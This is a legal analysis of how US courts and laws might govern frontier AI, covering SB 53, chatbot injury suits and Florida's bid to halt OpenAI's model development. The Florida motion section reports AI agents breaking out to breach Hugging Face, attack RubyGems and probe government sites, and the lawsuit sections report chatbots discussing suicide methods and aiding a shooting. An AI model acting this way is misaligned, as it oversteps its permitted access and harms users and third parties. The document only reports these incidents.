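SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks. Bernal's ruling on AB 2013 does not settle whether requiring this summary is constitutional, because listing data sources takes much less judgment than assessing whether a model might help to kill fifty people.

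A developer could make a respectable case against SB 53. The assessment is a prediction about rare events, so it resembles a climate-risk report. The state defines catastrophic risk, much as it supplied the categories in *X Corp.* Many of the feared disasters would require a terrorist or hacker to misuse the model, and the judges in the climate case distrusted reports about third parties. The subject is also politically contested, and a developer that shares Sacks's view would have to write at length about dangers it considers imaginary.

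Defenders of SB 53 can reply that it has a frontier developer report on the physical dangers of its own system and how it tests and secures that system, whereas the design code's assessments required a platform to judge what other people had posted and then restrict it. The developer may conclude that the risk is low, and it does not have to endorse anyone's views on AI policy. Buyers and investors have an interest in this information, which supports treating the report as commercial speech.

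This reply is persuasive for cyberattacks, stolen model weights and loss of control. It is a little weaker for weapons, because a chatbot's instructions for making one are text, and the usual safeguard is to stop the model from writing them. A court would probably distinguish this from censoring a third party, since the text comes from the developer's own product, though a developer might still call it a judgment about harmful content.

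Physical danger alone will not save a law, since climate change is physically dangerous too. The type of statement that each provision demands is likely to matter more:

| What a frontier law might require | Closest ruling | Outlook in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests on a model that is on sale | A company's own emissions: allowed | Good |
| The developer's existing safety policy | *X Corp.*: judges suggested that platforms' existing policies could be published | Fairly good |
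| A policy that covers risks defined by the state | *X Corp.*: reports on state-chosen categories blocked | Uncertain |
| A judgment of how likely a catastrophe is | Climate-risk reports and the design code's assessments: both blocked | Poor, unless the court treats it as a product warning |
| Risks from models used only inside the company | No close match | Uncertain, because there is no sale |

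California could try to defend SB 53 even under strict scrutiny, because preventing mass death is as compelling an interest as a state can have. It would still have to show that publication helps prevent it. The judges who considered climate disclosure had studies comparing emissions before and after companies began reporting them. No one can make a similar comparison for AI catastrophes, because they are too rare.

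California's 2026 chatbot law, SB 1119, may face the same compelled-speech question, because its risk assessments resemble the ones that the Ninth Circuit blocked in the state's 2022 design code. The state has a better argument this time, since an operator would be judging its own chatbot's replies rather than other people's posts. Even so, the ruling on the 2022 law has made SB 1119 easier to challenge.

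### Drafting around the problem

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, to tie the disclosure to a product and its development, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. Following this advice, SB 53 might require the results of specified tests instead of a summary of catastrophic risk. A developer would publish how often its model broke into a simulated network, how many attempts the model had, what those attempts cost and whether the model's safeguards were on.

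Under a facts-only law, the public would lose the developer's own conclusion. A reader who learns that a model correctly answered 60% of the virology questions on a test cannot tell whether that is alarming. The developer's biologists might think the test too easy, or have found a danger it does not measure, but the law would not require the developer to say so. Specified tests also go out of date quickly, so an agency would need the power to replace them.

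The state could supply the missing judgment itself by having developers send their results to an agency, whose experts would publish their own assessment. The First Amendment does not stop a government from giving its own opinion, and the judges in the climate litigation mentioned state-produced estimates as an alternative to company reports. But few states employ the experts this would require.

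Keeping the assessments confidential is a less reliable solution. The judges blocked the design code's assessments even though they were confidential. Requirements to report to an agency can survive if the reports are factual. *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025) treated the reports required by Oregon's drug-price rules as commercial speech and upheld the rules under intermediate scrutiny. Confidential reports might help a regulator, but outside researchers could not check them, and customers would learn nothing from them.

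Legislators could also regulate what developers do instead of what they publish. The judges in the climate case observed that California could limit emissions directly. An equivalent AI law would require developers to test their models, fix the faults they find and protect model weights, and inspectors would check that they had. Such a law would be less vulnerable to a compelled-speech claim, though a duty to block particular answers might raise other free-speech objections. But a law of this kind would be harder to pass. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed a duty of reasonable care, but signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. If courts make disclosure too difficult to require, legislators will be left with these stronger rules, which developers have fought hardest.

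The easiest precaution is to write each duty so that it can stand alone. The judges in the climate disclosure case sent SB 253 back to the lower court to decide whether its valid emissions-reporting requirements could survive without the invalid ones, and California may lose both. A frontier AI law could put the duties to disclose test results, safety policies and risk predictions in separate sections, and state that if a court finds one unconstitutional, the others remain in force.

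## Lawsuits over harm to minors and Florida's request to halt model development

Lawsuits largely avoid the compelled-speech rulings that blocked California's risk assessments, because ordering a company to pay damages to a bereaved family does not force it to publish an opinion. They also need no new statute. Since 2024, parents and state attorneys general have sued chatbot companies under general laws on defective products, negligence and misleading advertising.

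Florida has made the most far-reaching request. On 28 September 2026, in a case it had brought partly over harm to children, it asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by an outside party. The motion still appeared to be undecided in early December.

### When a chatbot counts as a product

To win a negligence case, an injured person must prove that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product caused harm, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A design can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because its dangers outweigh its benefits. Lawyers usually argue the second by pointing to a safer design that the company could have used.

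Product liability law has traditionally not covered information. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after using a reference book to pick wild mushrooms, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. Section 230 gives websites a further defence, but only for what other people post. In 2021 the same court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour. Section 230 did not protect Snap because the company had designed the filter itself.

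*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested these rules on a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to companion chatbots on Character.AI, including one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after that chatbot urged him to come home to it, according to his mother's complaint. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders back and licensed the company's technology.

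In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. The companies had argued that the chatbot's replies were protected speech. Conway was "not prepared" at that stage of the case to hold that they were, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. But she accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, so the company could still raise the First Amendment as a defence.

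Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas expressed in it. For example, failing to check users' ages was a design choice, even though the harm came through conversation.

Under that distinction, an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment and into another company's servers looks like a malfunctioning product. A chatbot that accurately explains how to make a nerve agent looks more like the mushroom book, although a lawyer could argue that the defect was the lack of a working safeguard.

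Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case and others brought by families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The filings did not disclose the terms. No jury heard Garcia's evidence, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to reject.

Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information it supplied. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the reply of a widow who says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She argues that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct.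 These cases have little to do with child safety, but their outcome may matter more to frontier AI than that of Garcia's suit, because a developer whose model helped a terrorist would make the same argument about factual information.

### Raine and the verdicts against Meta

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son over several months, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations. OpenAI has denied responsibility, saying that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

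The Raines' case also concerns how OpenAI decided to release the model. They allege that it squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch before a Google product. To prove this, they would need records of what the testers found and who overruled them, much the same records an overseer of frontier AI would want. The family also asked the court to order quarterly audits by an independent monitor. If a judge agreed, the order would subject OpenAI to outside audits in California that no legislation required.

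Two juries reached verdicts against Meta in March 2026, both in cases about social media rather than chatbots. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. They awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility. Years earlier, the judge had dismissed the strict product liability claims but allowed negligence claims over features such as endless scrolling. Families may therefore be able to win even where a court does not treat software as a product.

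The New Mexico case is more useful for frontier AI. The state's attorney general accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. The jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties under the state's consumer-protection law, which sets a maximum for each violation. The state did not have to trace a particular child's injury to a specific feature. Even before a model had hurt anyone, an attorney general could use a similar law against a developer that falsely claimed to have tested it for biological risks.

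### Florida's complaint of June 2026

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, called the suit the first by a state against OpenAI, according to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*.

EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) lists allegations of dangerous medical advice, help with planning killings, and instructions for children considering suicide. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Uthmeier's office used Adam Raine's death to illustrate the danger to minors. The office also relied on the Florida State University shooting, over which state prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation.

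The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts. Several are brought under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The others are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

In its count on children's privacy, Florida argues that violating the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is an unfair practice under Florida law, rather than suing under COPPA itself. COPPA requires an online service to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under that age use ChatGPT, that they can get an account by entering a false date of birth, and that OpenAI starts collecting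 their data before they have an account.

OpenAI used those references to move the case to federal court, arguing that they raised questions of federal law. In July, Florida asked Judge Aileen Cannon to send it back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal court returned the case in September. It found that it lacked jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law, and that "complete preemption", in which federal law governs a subject so fully that a state claim is treated as a federal one, did not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling decided only which court should hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue that federal law overrides some of Florida's claims.

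After more than three months, no court had considered whether ChatGPT was dangerous. But Florida did establish that a state can use a federal safety standard as evidence of what is unfair without necessarily losing control of the case to the federal courts, and other states could copy this approach. If Congress set testing standards for frontier models and left state law in place, an attorney general might enforce those standards in the same way.

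Florida's original complaint mentioned catastrophic risk only briefly. In the count on defective design, the state alleges that OpenAI and Altman knew ChatGPT could cause harm including, "according to them", the extinction of humanity, and released it anyway. The next paragraph covers "more immediately" relevant dangers: self-harm, violence and behavioural addiction among teenagers. In the same count, Florida proposes safer alternatives, including running the tests that OpenAI's scientists recommended and not dissolving its safety research teams. A court that accepted this argument would be treating a laboratory's safety staff as part of the product's design.

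### The motion of 28 September

The temporary injunction that Florida requested would go well beyond the orders listed in the complaint.

| Order sought against OpenAI | Complaint, June | Motion, September |
|---|---|---|
| Collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent | Yes | Yes |
| Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety | Yes | Yes |
| Keep all minors in Florida off ChatGPT | Not listed | Yes |
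| Stop ChatGPT from using first-person language and prolonging conversations | Not listed | Yes |
| Develop no new models without independent safety guardrails | Not listed | Yes |
| Pay damages and civil penalties | Yes | Not part of a temporary injunction |

Florida's new evidence was a series of incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, none of which related to children. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The agents had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and attacked RubyGems, which distributes code. They had also tried to hack US government websites and had got into an Australian portal for health statistics.

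Florida also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models misbehaved. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, point out that the incidents varied in severity and that most of those investigated so far had caused no known harm. The total by itself is therefore weak evidence of danger, and the successful break-ins are much stronger evidence.

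Uthmeier's office connected the incidents to public nuisance law, which lets a state stop conduct that harms public health or safety. It called OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), a repost of an Ars Technica report. Florida argued that only divine grace had so far kept one of the agents from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid.

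Florida's motion also quoted Paul Christiano, who had warned on joining OpenAI's board that month of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". An essay by OpenAI and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees had called for enforced slowdowns if necessary. Florida called its motion a rare request for an injunction that the defendants had publicly endorsed.

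OpenAI did not accept the invitation. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", and that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry rather than for one company. OpenAI had recently paused training on its most capable models until it had added safeguards. Florida can argue that by pausing, OpenAI conceded the danger and showed that stopping is practical, while OpenAI can argue that the pause leaves no emergency for a judge to deal with.

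Pusateri's point about a single company is sound, because a lawsuit binds only the parties to it. An order against OpenAI would leave Anthropic, Google and every foreign developer free to continue developing models, whereas a law like the one Amodei proposes would bind them all.

### Whether a judge could grant it

A Florida judge normally grants a temporary injunction only if the party asking for it is likely to win the case and to suffer irreparable harm without the order. Money must also be an inadequate remedy, and the order must serve the public interest. Florida courts often presume irreparable harm when the state enforces a statute, which helps Uthmeier on the parts of the motion about children's data and misleading claims.

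Florida's request to halt work on new models is harder to justify. Its original claims mostly concern how OpenAI designed ChatGPT and how it advertised and supplied it to people in Florida. An unreleased model has no users there, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. An order from a court in Highlands County would in effect regulate research in California, with consequences worldwide. An Australian court raised a similar objection when it refused to let the eSafety Commissioner control what X showed users in other countries. The US Constitution also limits how far one state may regulate business in the others.

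The limits of public nuisance law are unsettled, which makes it attractive to plaintiffs but unreliable. States used it against opioid manufacturers and won large settlements. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product. Although that ruling does not bind Florida courts, it shows how a court could accept that a danger is grave but leave it to legislators, as the US Supreme Court did with tobacco.

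If the judge granted the order, someone would have to decide which guardrails were good enough. In the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a federal court's 2002 decree created a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code. A similar committee of AI evaluators could sit inside OpenAI, much as Amodei wants evaluators to do. However, the Microsoft decree came four and a half years after the government sued.

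Florida's motion is nevertheless the clearest example so far of an attempt to extend a child-safety case to frontier AI. Within 17 weeks, the same office shifted the focus of the same lawsuit from teenagers' conversations to loss of control. The agent incidents triggered the change, and OpenAI's own warnings contributed to it. Florida used general legal tools that it could have used without mentioning children. The harm to young people gave it a reason to sue in June, so a case was already under way when the news about agents broke.

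### Deleting a model

Child-privacy law has produced one remedy that acts on the model itself. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, settled a case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were at least 13, and that the companies collected children's data without proper notice or parental consent.

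WW and Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data, and destroy any models or algorithms they had developed with it. The FTC had required the destruction of models before, including in a case against a photo app that trained facial recognition on its users' pictures. The reasoning is that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to collect. If the only penalty were a fine, a company might choose to pay it and keep the model.

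Florida alleges similar facts against OpenAI, claiming that children enter false birth dates and that OpenAI uses conversations to improve ChatGPT. But Florida's list of requested orders does not include deleting a model. In the privacy count, Florida does ask for "disgorgement", or giving up the gains from unlawful conduct, but courts usually apply that remedy to money.

Applying the WW remedy to a frontier model would be difficult. WW consented, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could force deletion on a company that resisted. A judge might well order a diet app's algorithm destroyed over children's data, but hesitate to destroy a model that was very expensive to train and that millions of people use, when only a tiny fraction of its training data was unlawful. OpenAI could offer to remove the data's influence instead, but nobody can do this reliably without retraining, and an outsider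 would struggle to check that it had worked. Developers also train new models on the output of old ones, so a court would have to decide how many generations to delete.

The remedy's main limit, which European data protection law shares, is that it depends on how the company got its data, not on what the model can do. Deleting a model also doesn't remove copies that thieves or customers have already downloaded. Still, the WW case gives frontier regulators an example of the US government requiring a company to destroy a model. Legislators could create a similar power that applies to models with dangerous capabilities.

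### Courts before a disaster

Of the legal tools in these lawsuits, the power to compel evidence transfers most easily to frontier AI oversight. Once a case survives a motion to dismiss, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Lawyers for the Raines or for Florida can request test results, internal warnings and incident logs that voluntary evaluators might never see. The lawyers don't need AI expertise to request this evidence, but someone on their team must be able to interpret it.

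Settlements limit how much the public learns from these lawsuits. A company that fears disclosure of its records can pay to end the case, and the documents may then stay secret. Families have good reason to accept, and it would be unfair to ask them to continue for the sake of a precedent. A state attorney general has more freedom to refuse a settlement or to insist that the documents be published as a condition of settling.

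Lawsuits may also discourage openness. Florida used several agent incidents against OpenAI that the company had itself described. If each disclosure becomes evidence in a lawsuit, company lawyers will advise engineers to record and publish less. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce the problem, because a developer could not avoid lawsuits by keeping quiet.

A court can also set a standard of care. If a jury found that a reasonable developer would have spent months testing a chatbot for conversations about suicide, other developers and their insurers would notice. The finding would probably influence how companies schedule all their pre-release tests, including those for cyberattacks. It would not establish which biological risks to test for or how much risk is acceptable.

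Most plaintiffs, however, must have been injured before they can sue. In 2021 the Supreme Court heard a case about credit files that wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. It ruled that people whose files the company had never sent to anyone could not claim damages in federal court, because the risk of harm was not enough. A person who fears that a future model will escape human control is in a much weaker position. Australia's new right to sue also requires an actual loss.

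Courts sometimes act in advance when the threat is specific. In April 2026 a woman asked for an emergency order that would make OpenAI cut off her former boyfriend's access to ChatGPT. She alleged that the chatbot had fed his delusions and generated dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill* (2026). She could name the user, describe what he had done and identify the account to close, whereas Florida can't say which future model would attack a power grid, or when.

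Causation would be difficult for different reasons in each kind of disaster. When a person uses a chatbot to plan a killing, the company can blame the killer. After a biological attack, it could blame the attacker and add that the instructions might have been available elsewhere. If an agent breaks into a computer network without being told to, the developer has no one so obvious to blame. Once damage has occurred, liability law may therefore be easier to apply to loss of control than to weapons. Before then, a judge would have to rely on conflicting expert forecasts about an unprecedented event.

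Attorneys general are better placed than families to sue early, because they can seek penalties for deception and orders against a nuisance without finding a victim. Their safest claim is probably deception, which New Mexico won on. Few judges would want to decide whether a model could end civilisation, but courts regularly decide whether advertising for ordinary products is true, and they could decide in the same way whether a developer ran the safety tests it advertised.
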